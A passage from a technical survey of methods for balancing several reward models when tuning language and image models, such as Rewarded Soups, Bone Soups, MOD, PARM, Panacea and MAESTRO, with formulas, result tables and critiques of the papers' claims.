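If all the matrices are equal, they cancel and leave w₁θ₁ + … + wₙθₙ, the average that the method uses. If they differ, the formula weights the experts differently in each direction, so a single set of coefficients can't reproduce it. The quadratic assumption is plausible only if the experts stay close to their starting point, which is why the method depends on pre-training.

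### How well the averages did

In the main experiments on text, Rame and colleagues used PPO and LoRA to tune LLaMA-7B, a language model already trained to follow instructions, to summarise texts. One reward model scored completeness and the other factuality. On both datasets, the averaged models lay above the straight line between the experts, as the first hypothesis requires.

Hypervolume in this paper is the area left uncovered, so lower is better. The separate runs left 7 per cent less area uncovered than Rewarded Soups on Reuters news (0.340 against 0.367) and 1 per cent more on Reddit posts (1.186 against 1.176). This is a very good result for Rewarded Soups, which used only two training runs, though the Reuters figures suggest that it cannot reach a small part of the front. When results were averaged over all possible preference weights, matching Rewarded Soups took many more than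 two separate runs.

For image captions, the rewards were standard metrics that compare a generated caption with human-written ones. BLEU measures how many of the generated caption's words appear in the human captions, and ROUGE measures how many of the human captions' words appear in the generated one. Here the two fronts had the same hypervolume, 0.140, and using the user's weights as coefficients was close to optimal. An equal average of five experts, one per metric, beat the starting model on every metric except CIDEr, which that model had already been optimised for.

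The image generator was a diffusion model with 2.2 billion parameters. Its two reward models, ava and cafe, both scored aesthetics but were trained on different sets of images. To make an expert for each reward, the researchers generated 10,000 images, discarded the lower-scoring half and tuned a tenth of the network on the rest, giving more weight to images with higher scores. The ava expert also improved on cafe, but the cafe expert scored poorly on ava. Even so, mixing 10 or 20 per cent of the cafe expert into the ava expert produced a model that dominated the ava expert, scoring higher on both rewards.

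On images, Rewarded Soups had a better front than training on weighted sums, and Rame and colleagues count this as support for Pareto coverage. It is better evidence that the weighted-sum runs fell short of their optimum, because no model can beat a fully optimized run on the weighted sum it was trained on. Merging was less impressive in a task where a model must locate an object from a description. Tuning for small objects made the model worse on large ones, and an equal average of experts for small, medium and large objects only recovered the starting model's performance.

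### Training the experts on mixtures

Xie and colleagues show what can go wrong when rewards differ in steepness. A model has two parameters, x and y, and the rewards are

- r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²
- r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The experts are at the reward peaks, (1, 1) and (3, −1). With equal weights, Rewarded Soups takes the midpoint, (2, 0), where the average of the two rewards is −3.5. The best average is −2.6, at (2, −0.6), which is closer to r₂'s peak because r₂ is four times as steep as r₁ in y. The midpoint isn't on the Pareto front, because moving to (1.6, −0.26) improves both rewards, from −2 to −1.96 and from −5 to −4.13.

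Bone Soups trains each expert on a mixture of the rewards. In the example, one expert gets 0.6 of r₁ and 0.4 of r₂, and the other gets the reverse. Their optima are about (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71), and the midpoint, (2, −0.58), is almost exactly the optimum for equal weights. The front is a curve in parameter space, and a straight line between two nearby points on a curve stays closer to it than a line between its ends.

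The method has to correct the merging coefficients for the mixtures. With n rewards, expert i puts a share β on reward i and divides the rest equally among the others. If the columns of a matrix B hold these mixtures, then merging with coefficients λ corresponds to preference weights Bλ, and the coefficients for a user with weights w are

λ = B⁻¹w.

With two rewards and β at 0.7, a user who wants weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gets coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25. When Xie and colleagues skipped this correction and used the preference weights directly as coefficients, the merged models did worse than Rewarded Soups on one of three question-answering tests and only slightly better on the other two.

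For users with extreme preferences, the formula extrapolates. Someone who cares only about the first reward gets coefficients of 1.75 and −0.75 at β = 0.7, and 3 and −2 at β = 0.6. In the two-parameter example, the coefficients at β = 0.6 give the point (1, 0.06), where r₁ is −0.87, while the ordinary expert for r₁ reaches the maximum of 0. Bone Soups may therefore lose accuracy at the ends of the front, although it gains accuracy in the middle.

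Xie and colleagues tested Llama-2 7B on dialogue and summaries, and the smaller T5-large on question answering. They picked β from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 after training with each value for a fifth of the usual steps. Lee and colleagues, who propose a rival method, later repeated the comparison with β at 0.7 and five random seeds. In this table, a higher hypervolume is better, and only figures in the same row are comparable.

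| Test | Rewards | Rewarded Soups | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | Helpful, harmless | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Original paper | Helpful, humorous | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Original paper | Faithful, preferred summary | 0.61 | 1.12 |
| Original paper | Factual, relevant | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Original paper | Complete, relevant | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Original paper | Factual, complete | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Re-run | Helpful, harmless | 8.79 | 9.48 |
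| Re-run | Helpful, humorous | 5.54 | 6.98 |
| Re-run | Faithful, good summary | 0.92 | 1.47 |

Bone Soups has the best result in every row, and the re-run by Lee and colleagues is the more convincing evidence because they had no reason to favour the method. They also left out an optional last step, which moves the merged model further from the starting model by an amount tuned on validation data. According to them, the released code tunes this amount on data that overlap with the training set. Bone Soups still outperforms Rewarded Soups without that step.

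In their re-run, the front also collapsed for some values of β, most clearly at 0.6, which they describe as the original paper's recommended value. This may be because the formula for λ gives coefficients of 3 and −2 at that value, which amplify any random differences between the two experts left over from training. A larger β avoids this but also makes Bone Soups more like Rewarded Soups.

### Filtering the data before training

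Xu and colleagues approach the same problem through the training data. They start from a bound on what merging can cost. Let L be a loss and d the distance between two experts in parameter space. A second-order expansion around the starting model gives

L(merged) ≤ λL(θ₁) + (1 − λ)L(θ₂) + ½ λ(1 − λ) · K · d²,

where K limits how sharply the loss can curve. Halving the distance between the experts reduces the last term to a quarter. The bound is a worst case, and where the loss curves upward like a bowl, merging lowers the loss instead.

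Their method, VC-Soup (VC stands for value consistency), keeps the experts close by training them only on pairs of answers about which the rewards agree. For each pair, it takes the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer on every reward, after putting the rewards on a common scale. The consistency score is the cosine of the angle between these gaps and a vector of ones:

(Δ₁ + … + Δₙ) / (√n · √(Δ₁² + … + Δₙ²)).

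The method scores each preference pair by the gaps in reward between the preferred and rejected answers. Gaps of (1, 1) score 1, gaps of (1, 0) score 0.71 and gaps of (1, −1) score 0. The method drops pairs that score below a threshold, trains one expert per quality on the remaining pairs with DPO, and averages the experts' parameters as Rewarded Soups does. With two rewards and a threshold of 0.7, almost all the pairs it keeps are ones in which the preferred answer is at least as good as the rejected one on both rewards.

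The experiments used Llama-2 7B and Anthropic's public dataset of about 160,000 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with 200 prompts held back for testing. These are the average reward-model scores with and without the filter:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −0.27 | −0.52 |
| Helpfulness expert, all data | 2.37 | −2.56 |
| Harmlessness expert, all data | −1.62 | 1.12 |
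| Average of these two | 1.62 | −0.01 |
| Helpfulness expert, filtered data | 2.10 | 0.12 |
| Harmlessness expert, filtered data | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| Average of the filtered experts | 2.20 | 0.57 |

The last row dominates the plain average by a wide margin, but much of the improvement comes before any merging, since the filtered helpfulness expert alone dominates the plain average. Merging it with the filtered harmlessness expert adds 0.10 points of helpfulness and 0.45 of harmlessness. The filtered experts are closer together in parameter space and point in more similar directions, as the bound requires.

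Making the experts more similar gives the user less to choose from, and two identical experts would merge perfectly but offer no choice at all. The filtered experts differ by 0.6 points in harmlessness, compared with 3.7 for the unfiltered ones. Xu and colleagues observe that the fronts become shorter as the threshold rises. The most harmless model available is still an unfiltered expert, which scores 1.12. The filter also discards pairs whose preferred answer is far more helpful but slightly more harmful, with gaps of, for example, 2 in helpfulness and −0.5 in harmlessness. Such pairs contain most of the information about how people trade one quality against the other.

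With honesty added as a third quality, VC-Soup scored 2.62 for helpfulness, 0.11 for harmlessness and 4.44 for honesty, while plain averaging scored 1.28, −1.38 and 0.68. DPO on a weighted sum of the three losses scored 1.78, 0.46 and 2.04, so VC-Soup did not dominate it, because DPO scored higher for harmlessness. The paper ranks VC-Soup first by the mean of the three scores, but that mean depends heavily on honesty, which ranges from −14 to 4 across the tested models, while the other two scores each range over only about four points.

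### Mixing the next-token probabilities

In the captioning experiment, Rame and colleagues also tried averaging the experts' predictions instead of their parameters. This gave better captions at twice the running cost. Multi-objective decoding (MOD), which Shi and colleagues proposed in 2024, does something similar for language models. At each step, every expert reads the text so far, h, and gives a probability for each possible next token t. MOD combines them as

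p(t | h) = π₁(t | h)^(w₁) · … · πₙ(t | h)^(wₙ) / Z(h),

where Z(h) makes the probabilities sum to one over the vocabulary. It draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. Changing the weights requires no new model, and the experts may have different architectures provided that they share a vocabulary.

The rule resembles the product formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, but that formula rescales whole answers once per prompt, while MOD rescales at every token, dividing by a Z(h) that depends on the tokens already chosen. MOD's probability for a complete answer is therefore the product of the experts' probabilities for that answer, each raised to its weight, divided by all the Z(h) along the way. When all the weights are positive, Z(h) is 1 if the experts' next-token distributions are identical and less than 1 otherwise, so MOD gives too much probability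 to answers along which those distributions differ.

In a two-token example, two experts with equal weights each start with A or B, half the time each. After A, both always continue with C. After B, the first expert continues with D 90 per cent of the time and E 10 per cent, and the second does the reverse.

| Answer | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Sequence-level optimum | MOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A C | 50% | 50% | 62.5% | 50% |
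| B D | 45% | 5% | 18.75% | 25% |
| B E | 5% | 45% | 18.75% | 25% |

The optimum starts with B less often, because at least one expert would rarely choose each continuation of B. MOD cannot account for this at the first token, where the experts agree perfectly. Correcting the error would require summing over all possible continuations, which next-token mixing is meant to avoid.

With n experts, MOD needs n passes through a full-sized model for each token, while a parameter average needs one. The extra computation doesn't always improve results. In the dialogue and summary tests of Xie and colleagues, MOD's hypervolumes were 1.08, 1.09 and 0.62, and those of Rewarded Soups were 1.06, 1.12 and 0.61. Such similar scores make sense if the experts have stayed close to their starting model, because a network's raw outputs, before they become probabilities, then change almost linearly with its parameters.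 Averaging the parameters therefore roughly averages these outputs, which amounts to multiplying the probabilities as MOD does.

*PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger difference. On a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, MOD reached a hypervolume of 90.0 and Rewarded Soups 69.8. The experts were trained using DPO with β = 0.01, a tenth of the value Xu and colleagues used. A weaker penalty lets the experts move further apart, which could explain why averaging their parameters worked less well.

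### Guiding a frozen model

Rewarded Soups and MOD both require a tuned copy of the full model for every reward, which is costly for a model with 65 billion parameters. Guided decoding leaves the large model frozen and trains a smaller language model, the guide, to influence its choice of words. The guide ρ is itself a reward model: its score for an answer is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to the answer's tokens. Putting this reward into the formula for the penalised optimum, and again rescaling at every token, gives

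p(t | h) ∝ π₀(t | h) · ρ(t | h)^(1/β).

GenARM, an earlier method, trains one guide per quality on pairs of answers and combines their scores using the user's weights. Lin and colleagues object that separately trained guides may conflict when combined, and that every guide must run for each token. Their method, PARM (preference-aware autoregressive reward model), uses a single guide that takes the preference weights as an input.

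The preference weights enter through a modified LoRA, in which the added product is BWA instead of BA and W is a small square matrix. In the experiments, W is 8×8. One 4×4 block is the same for all users, a linear layer computes another from the preference weights, and the remaining entries are zero. At each training step, the algorithm draws random preference weights, computes the second block, measures the guide's loss on a batch of pairs for each quality, and reduces the sum of these losses, weighted by the preference weights it drew.

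Lin and colleagues prove that BWA can combine r² independent matrices at rank r, where BA combines only r, and conclude that PARM's form is more expressive. This makes no difference for any one user, since BW could replace B in an ordinary LoRA, but it gives the guide more ways to change from one user to another. Their tests support the two-block design, which reached a hypervolume of 113.4, compared with 104.4 when all of W depended on the preferences and 101.8 for an older scheme with a diagonal W.

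They also claim that minimising the weighted loss makes the guide Pareto optimal. This is true of the losses on preference pairs if training is perfect and the weights are positive. However, the fronts in the experiments consist of reward-model scores for text that the guide and the frozen model produce together, and the proof does not cover those scores.

The results below list hypervolume, then mean inner product, which is the average weighted sum users receive at the weights they asked for. Higher is better for both. In the first row, MOD mixes two tuned copies of the seven-billion-parameter model. In the other rows, MOD uses small tuned models to guide the frozen seven-billion-parameter model.

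| Test | Rewarded Soups | MOD | GenARM | PARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, two qualities | 69.8 / 1.40 | 90.0 / 2.15 | 99.3 / 0.80 | 113.4 / 2.59 |
| 65B model with 7B guides, two qualities | not tested | 96.6 / 2.94 | 114.8 / 1.81 | 121.7 / 3.46 |
| 7B model with 1.1B guides, three qualities | not tested | 42.9 / 0.92 | 44.4 / 0.93 | 82.1 / 1.42 |

PARM leads throughout, though its margin in hypervolume over GenARM shrinks to 6 per cent on the largest model. One measure is not enough to compare the methods. In its first two results, GenARM covers more of the reward space than MOD but has the lowest inner product, so the trade-offs are available but users don't get the ones they request. PARM's intermediate settings can also produce sensible answers. When asked how to commit insurance fraud without getting caught, PARM listed methods if all the weight was on helpfulness and refused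 if it was all on harmlessness. With equal weights, it advised making accurate claims with proper documentation.

The paper says that using one guide instead of k makes inference k times faster, but this applies only to the guides. In the test with three qualities, generating 512 tokens took 39 seconds with PARM's single guide, 48 with GenARM's three and 59 with MOD. The whole system was only 1.24 times as fast with one guide as with three, because the frozen seven-billion-parameter model has to run for every token either way.

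## Experiments with one model that takes the weights as input

PARM feeds the user's preference weights to a small guide model, but the large model can also take them, or something computed from them, as input. Training then covers the intermediate trade-offs instead of relying on merging models to produce them. However, the network may learn to ignore the extra input, so besides achieving a good front, its outputs must change gradually and in the right direction as the user changes the weights.

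### Target scores in the prompt

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, avoid reinforcement learning altogether. Their prompts state the scores that the answer should get:

1. Score every answer in a dataset with all the reward models, standardise the scores and write them into the prompt to one decimal place. Then fine-tune the model to reproduce each answer from its prompt and scores. Bad answers stay in, because they teach the model what low scores mean.
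2. Few answers in the dataset score well on everything, so let the tuned model write more. Ask for the maximum on every reward but one, and for a random value on that one. Discard answers that fall in the lower 70 per cent on every reward, and fine-tune again on the rest, together with original answers that pass the same filter.
3. When a user states preference weights, convert them into target scores and put those in the prompt.

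The last step converts the user's weights into a target score for each reward. The main experiments set the target to the maximum for every reward whose weight is at least 1/n, where n is the number of rewards, and lower the other targets in proportion to their weights. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the first target is the maximum and the second is 60 per cent of the way from the lowest score to the highest. With equal weights, both targets are the maximum. A simpler rule that used each weight directly as a fraction of the score range would put both of these targets at the halfway point, so a user who cares equally about two qualities would be asking for mediocre answers on both.

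Yang and colleagues adapted this rule from a simplified problem in which they assume the shape of the attainable scores. If the shape is a quarter-circle, for example, the best targets are proportional to the weights. Both rules worked about equally well, and both beat the obvious one. But the true front may have another shape, and the model may be unable to write a response that gets the maximum on two conflicting rewards. When a user requests one, the training doesn't guarantee that the model's answer is the best compromise for the user's weights.

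On Llama-2 7B, the fronts Yang and colleagues plotted for Rewards-in-Context lie outside those of Rewarded Soups and of five separate reinforcement-learning runs, for two pairs of assistant rewards and two pairs of summary rewards. The lead is largest on summaries, partly because Rewards-in-Context started from the base model. The other methods started from a model fine-tuned on preferred summaries, which had lost some of the base model's faithfulness. Rewards-in-Context took 153 GPU hours with two rounds of step 2, compared with 623 for Rewarded Soups and 1,477 for the five runs.

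Yang and colleagues also tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator with a billion parameters, on 120,000 images scored for beauty and for how well the file compresses. As the weight on beauty rises, the pictures gain detail and compress less well. They present mainly example pictures as evidence and don't compare the results with another method.

### Weights inside the network

Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, put the preference weights directly into the model's parameters. They use a form of LoRA based on the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each the product of a column and a row. A number called a singular value sets the strength of each piece. Panacea learns eight pieces that all users share and adds one for each quality, with the user's weight as its strength:

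W = W₀ + (σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ₈u₈v₈ᵀ) + s · (w₁a₁b₁ᵀ + … + wₙaₙbₙᵀ).

Here W₀ is the frozen original matrix, and s is a scaling factor learned separately for each matrix. The learned singular values mostly lay between 0.01 and 0.00001, so a weight of 0.5 would overwhelm them without scaling. Fixed scaling factors from 1 down to 0.00001 all gave clearly worse fronts than learned ones.

Each training step has three parts:

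1. Draw a random set of preference weights and insert it into every adapted matrix.
2. Compute each quality's objective for the resulting model. This can be the penalised reward, the DPO objective or the ordinary fine-tuning objective.
3. Combine the objectives using the same preference weights, by weighted sum or Chebyshev scalarisation, and update the columns, rows, shared singular values and scaling factors.

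Once Panacea is trained, its parameters change linearly with the preference weights, much as they do in Rewarded Soups, but Panacea's training includes the mixtures. Because the parameters change linearly, a small change in the preference weights changes the network only slightly, although the rewards can change unevenly.

Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea recovers the whole front if the model can reach the optimum for every set of weights and can represent every distribution over answers. They call these assumptions easy to satisfy, but the first comes close to assuming the conclusion. The second is very unlikely to hold exactly, because Panacea uses only ten pieces per matrix for two qualities.

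In the main experiment, Zhong and colleagues tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama model for helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails, a public dataset that labels the two separately. Panacea reached a hypervolume of 915, against 517 for Rewarded Soups. Its front was also better than that of eleven models trained separately, one for each set of preference weights. They suggest that learning one trade-off helps with the others. As in the Rewarded Soups comparison, the separate runs must have stopped short of their optimum.

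They also measured how evenly the points lie along the front. Panacea's points were more evenly spaced than those of Rewarded Soups in this experiment, but less evenly spaced when they started from Llama 2. Panacea's front was also larger in the Llama 2 experiment, though, which widens the gaps between a fixed number of points. With conciseness as a third reward, most of the Rewarded Soups models bunched in one corner, while Panacea's spread out.

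The remaining tests are weaker evidence of how good the answers users get would be. The DPO comparison measures how often the model ranks labelled pairs of answers correctly. Panacea's lead in hypervolume was small there, at 0.322 to 0.319 on the first Llama model. Another test measures how well the model predicts texts written in ten styles, from humorous to sycophantic. Panacea scored 0.12 and Rewarded Soups 0.01, but this test doesn't evaluate the model's own answers.

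A more flexible option is a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the parameters of another network. PARM's linear layer is a very small hypernetwork. Zhong and colleagues decided against a full-sized one because even a rank-8 LoRA for a seven-billion-parameter model has nearly 20 million numbers, and they expected training to be difficult and unstable. *HyperPALoRA* uses a hypernetwork to generate a complete LoRA for each set of preference weights. An extra loss term directly encourages smooth control by making the results similar for neighbouring weights and different for distant ones. The experiments used standard multi-task learning benchmarks and no generative models, so it is unclear whether the approach works for chatbots or image generators.

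### Weights in words

A language model responds to instructions, so a developer can write the weights into the prompt. MO-ODPO, which Gupta and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this with an online version of DPO. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the method draws a set of weights at each training step, adds it to a prompt and has the model write two answers. The DPO loss then makes the answer with the higher weighted sum of rewards more probable.

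Only the order of the two answers affects the loss, so the model learns to respond to the weights from pairs where changing the weights changes which answer wins. If one answer scores (0.8, 0.3) and the other (0.5, 0.6), the first answer wins when the first reward has a weight of 0.7, and the second answer wins when that weight is 0.3. If the answers score (0.8, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.3), the first always wins, and the model learns nothing about the trade-off from the pair. The rewards also need similar scales, so MO-ODPO first converts each to a range of roughly 0 to 1.

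Gupta and colleagues reported that MO-ODPO produced a well-spread front when they trained all the parameters of PaLM 2, a Google language model. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented it with LoRA on LLaMA-2-7B, the front collapsed to a small region, and more training moved it forward slightly without widening it. They attribute this to their setting, since a smaller model may not produce different enough answers to begin with, and they leave MO-ODPO out of their main comparison.

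Their own method, MAESTRO, published in October 2026, uses the same kind of input. A prompt might begin "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each quality. Without the descriptions, the model covered less of the front's extremes. Unlike MO-ODPO, MAESTRO trains with PPO, so the size of a reward difference affects training as well as its direction.

### Which weights to sample

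All of these methods except Rewards-in-Context draw preference weights at random during training, usually from a Dirichlet distribution. This is a distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one, with one positive parameter αᵢ for each entry. With two rewards and α = (1, 1), every split of the weight is equally likely. Larger values make balanced splits more likely. One of the two rewards gets more than 0.9 of the weight in 41 per cent of draws at α = (0.5, 0.5), 20 per cent at (1, 1) and 0.2 per cent at (5, 5).

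Lee and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with these three settings. The centre-heavy setting (5, 5) worked best for harmlessness against helpfulness. It worked worst for humour against helpfulness because the front collapsed, while (0.5, 0.5) recovered much of the front. Gupta and colleagues also found that the best α for MO-ODPO depended on the benchmark, with 1.0 best on one and 0.7 on another.

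The degree of conflict between the rewards may explain the difference. On answers from a model tuned for neither quality, the harmlessness and helpfulness reward models ranked two answers in the same order only 26 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for humour and helpfulness. When two rewards conflict strongly, shifting a weight from 0.4 to 0.6 can change which answer is best, so training on balanced weights is enough to teach the model to respond to them. When the rewards conflict less, the model may need training on more extreme weights.

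The distribution used to sample the weights during training matters because a real network has to share its parameters among all users. Suppose an update raises the weighted score by one point for 90 per cent of the sampled weights and lowers it by one point for the other 10 per cent. The average rises by 0.8, so training favours the update, even though it makes the model worse for everyone in the smaller group. With unlimited capacity and perfect training, the distribution would not matter, because a model that is optimal for every set of weights is optimal under any distribution over them.

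### MAESTRO's moving distribution

MAESTRO replaces the average with a worst case. If J_w(θ) is the weighted score that the model with parameters θ achieves when a user asks for weights w, the objective is

maximise over θ the minimum over α of the average of J_w(θ) for w drawn from Dirichlet(α).

An adversary chooses α, which sets a distribution over preference weights, to make the model's average score low. The model then trains on weights drawn from this distribution. Training therefore covers a neighbourhood of weights instead of one worst set, and it doesn't change abruptly when the worst set changes. Each iteration has two stages.

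In the first, the algorithm draws eight prompts and eight sets of weights from the current distribution, has the model answer, and scores the answers. It converts each reward into a soft rank between 0 and 1 within the batch, so that a reward on a large scale can't dominate. The payoff Rⱼ of answer j is the weighted sum of these ranks. For each quality i, the algorithm then computes

gᵢ = average over j of (Rⱼ − R̄) · (log wⱼᵢ − E[log wᵢ]),

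where R̄ is the mean payoff, wⱼᵢ is the weight on quality i for answer j, and E[log wᵢ] is the expected log-weight under the current distribution. If answers with a high weight on quality i had low payoffs, gᵢ is negative. The update is

αᵢ ← αᵢ · exp(−η gᵢ), kept between 0.001 and 100,

so αᵢ then grows and later draws put more weight on that quality. Multiplying keeps αᵢ positive, which adding might not. With two rewards, η at 0.1, α at (1, 1) and g at (−0.5, 0.5), the new α is about (1.05, 0.95), and the average weight on the first quality rises from 0.5 to 0.525. If both values grow, the draws move towards balanced weights.

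In the second stage, the model answers 64 prompts with preference weights from the updated distribution. The algorithm uses a separate value estimate for each reward to compute that reward's advantage, adds up the advantages using the preference weights, and makes an ordinary PPO update on the raw rewards. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the adversary's step is a heuristic, not an exact gradient of the stated objective.

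The adversary picks weights where the model scores low, even if no model could score higher there. In the earlier example with chatbots A, B and C, the best available weighted sum is 8 when all the weight is on one quality but only 6 for some balanced weights. The adversary would therefore favour the middle even if the steerable model were perfect. Lee and colleagues find much lower scores in the middle than at the ends and conclude that training concentrates there. This makes the result on humour hard to explain, because fixed sampling that favoured the centre failed on the same pair. One possible explanation is that MAESTRO starts with uniform sampling and shifts gradually, so the model learns the extremes first.

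The adaptive version matched or beat all three fixed distributions on both pairs. The gain was modest for the harmlessness and helpfulness pair and much larger for the humour and helpfulness pair.

### MAESTRO against its rivals

Lee and colleagues gave every method the same LLaMA-2-7B model, LoRA settings and training data, and tested the two-reward fronts at eleven sets of weights. The table gives mean hypervolumes over five random seeds and the training time on Nvidia A100 processors for harmlessness and helpfulness. The first two reward pairs use BeaverTails, and the third uses summaries of Reddit posts. The fronts of the eleven separate runs appear only in plots, where MAESTRO matches or exceeds them on the assistant tasks.

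| Method | Harmless, helpful | Humorous, helpful | Good, faithful summary | A100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven separate runs | plots only | plots only | plots only | 101.94 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 | 20.12 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 | 8.95 |

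On the two assistant pairs, MAESTRO's lead is several times the variation between seeds. It also has the highest average weighted score on these pairs, and its worst score is higher than any other method's, at 0.76 against 0.41 for Bone Soups on harmlessness and helpfulness. The fourth measure is the gap between the scores for the best-served and worst-served weights. MAESTRO has the smallest gap at 1.16, but Panacea's is only slightly larger at 1.25, even though its worst score is 0.32. A gap can be small because the model's outputs don't depend on the weights and score equally badly for all of them.

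The summary results are much weaker. MAESTRO leads by only 0.01 in hypervolume, far less than the variation between seeds, and ranks fourth of five on the worst score, the measure closest to its training objective. The two summary rewards rank answers almost independently, so one answer can often do well on both and there is little trade-off to learn. With a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO's front shrank to a single point, and even the separate runs barely spread out.

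These results reverse some of the original papers' rankings. Rewards-in-Context and Panacea both beat Rewarded Soups in their developers' experiments but lose to it here on both assistant pairs, though Rewards-in-Context still beats it on summaries. The comparison is not neutral, because MAESTRO's developers ran it. They also had to rebuild Panacea because they had no usable code, though they tried several learning rates for it. MAESTRO stayed ahead when they re-scored the answers to harmlessness and helpfulness prompts with unseen reward models.

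Each of the eleven separate runs took about 9.3 hours, as did each of the two Rewarded Soups experts. MAESTRO takes about as long as one such run because it trains one model for one pass through the data, while Rewards-in-Context and Panacea used extra stages or passes. The compute ratios between methods depend heavily on how long each run lasts. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, where a separate run took about 295 GPU hours, Rewards-in-Context used a quarter as much compute as Rewarded Soups, rather than slightly more as it did here.

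Two further experiments test whether the model responds to the weights. In the first, Lee and colleagues changed only the wording of the prompts for a model trained on one pair of qualities, so that they named the other pair. Its results traced most of a front, with a range four to five times as wide as the starting model's with the same prompts. Only one quality was new, since both pairs include helpfulness.

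The second experiment suggests that the model doesn't respond fully to the weights. If a model with two rewards ignored the weights, each reward would influence it at half strength on average, while the KL penalty would keep its full strength. Dividing the penalty by the number of rewards would correct for this. MAESTRO's fronts improved when Lee and colleagues made that change, as expected if the model had only partly learned to use the weights. The smaller penalty also let the model move further from the starting model, which may account for some of the gain.

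### A slider for images and video

Golan, Finkelson and colleagues (2026), in *ParetoSlider*, train flow models that take preference weights as an input. They start from DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement-learning method that generates a group of pictures for one prompt and compares each picture's reward with the rest of the group, as GRPO does. It turns the advantage A into a number ρ = 0.5 + A/10, limited to the range from 0 to 1. Then it mixes noise back into the finished picture and asks the network for the direction between picture and noise. The loss is

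ρ · ‖v₊ − v‖² + (1 − ρ) · ‖v₋ − v‖²,

where v is the true direction. To get v₊, the method takes a small step from an older network's prediction towards the current one's, and to get v₋ it takes the same step the opposite way. A good picture has ρ above 0.5, so training pulls the network towards reproducing it. A bad picture has the opposite effect.

ParetoSlider changes this procedure in three ways:

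- For each prompt, it draws preference weights from a uniform Dirichlet distribution. With a fixed probability it replaces them with a corner, where one reward has all the weight, or with a mix of only two rewards when there are more. A continuous distribution would never produce these cases exactly.
- It standardises each reward within the group, computes a separate loss for each, and adds the losses using the preference weights. Golan and colleagues call this late scalarisation.
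- Small added networks turn the weights into signals that adjust the model's internal layers. Their output starts near zero, so they don't disturb the original model at first.

Because the loss is linear in ρ and the weights sum to one, adding the separate losses is the same as computing one loss with the weighted average of the ρ values. The benefit of late scalarisation must therefore come from standardising each reward before weighting it.

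Golan and colleagues compared late scalarisation with weighting the rewards first and with a smooth version of Chebyshev scalarisation. All three reached similar fronts, but the other two tended to collapse towards photorealism at intermediate weights, while late scalarisation changed more gradually. This difference would hardly affect the hypervolume, but a user moving the slider would notice it.

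Where the weights enter the model also matters. Adding them to the prompt as extra learned tokens gave weak control, and the pictures drifted towards one of the two styles. Using the weights to adjust the internal layers worked better. MAESTRO works with weights written as text, but it starts from a language model and uses ordinary words, whereas the learned tokens had no meaning before training.

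The main test used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with photorealism and resemblance to a sketch as the rewards. A second test used FLUX Kontext, an image editor, with rewards for following the instruction and preserving the original picture. Golan and colleagues evaluated 100 prompts at five sets of weights, mostly with scorers other than the training rewards. The table gives the hypervolume, followed by the number of tested settings that were undominated.

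| Method | Photo or sketch | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| ParetoSlider | 0.870 (5 of 5) | 0.574 (5 of 5) |
| Rewritten prompts | 0.827 (2 of 3) | 0.459 (3 of 3) |
| Separate fixed-weight models | 0.435 (2 of 5) | 0.516 (4 of 5) |
| Flow-Multi | 0.683 (1 of 1) | not tested |
| Text guidance | not tested | 0.561 (3 of 4) |
| Image guidance | not tested | 0.395 (1 of 4) |

Flow-Multi trains one model on the undominated pictures in each batch and has no slider. The guidance methods use existing image-editor settings that strengthen the influence of the instruction or the source picture.

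ParetoSlider has the highest hypervolume in both tests, but two simpler alternatives come close. Asking a language model to rewrite the prompt as a photo, a sketch or a blend reaches 95 per cent of ParetoSlider's hypervolume with only three settings. In the editing test, varying the text guidance setting reaches 98 per cent without any training. With 100 prompts and no reported variation between runs, such small gaps could be noise. The stronger evidence for ParetoSlider is that all five of its settings were undominated in both tests, so each step along the slider gave up some of one quality for more of the other. The separate models did badly on photos and sketches, but their training weighted the rewards before standardising them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having one steerable model.

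Photorealism and sketchiness are also a more convenient pair than a realistic one, since they are styles and few people need a precise mix of them. Editing is closer to a real conflict, because a user who turns a portrait into an armoured warrior may still want to recognise the face. In the examples, fine details such as freckles remain when preservation has a high weight and disappear as the weight shifts towards the instruction.

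For video, Golan and colleagues tuned LTX-2, a model with 19 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts, with photorealism and 3D animation as the two rewards. One vision-language model scored eight frames of each clip for both styles, using different instructions for each. The example clips at three settings change from animation to a plausible blend to realistic footage. However, the hypervolume comparisons cover only images and editing, not video.

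## Experiments that balance several rewards within one training run

Many developers want one model that does well on several rewards and don't need to adjust the trade-off after training. Joint training gives them such a model. Comparing two joint runs can show that one model dominates the other, but each run adds only one point to a plot, so showing a front still takes repeated runs or a model that takes the reward weights as input.

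The simplest joint training adds the rewards up, and most of the methods below start from a problem with that sum.

### How one reward takes over a sum

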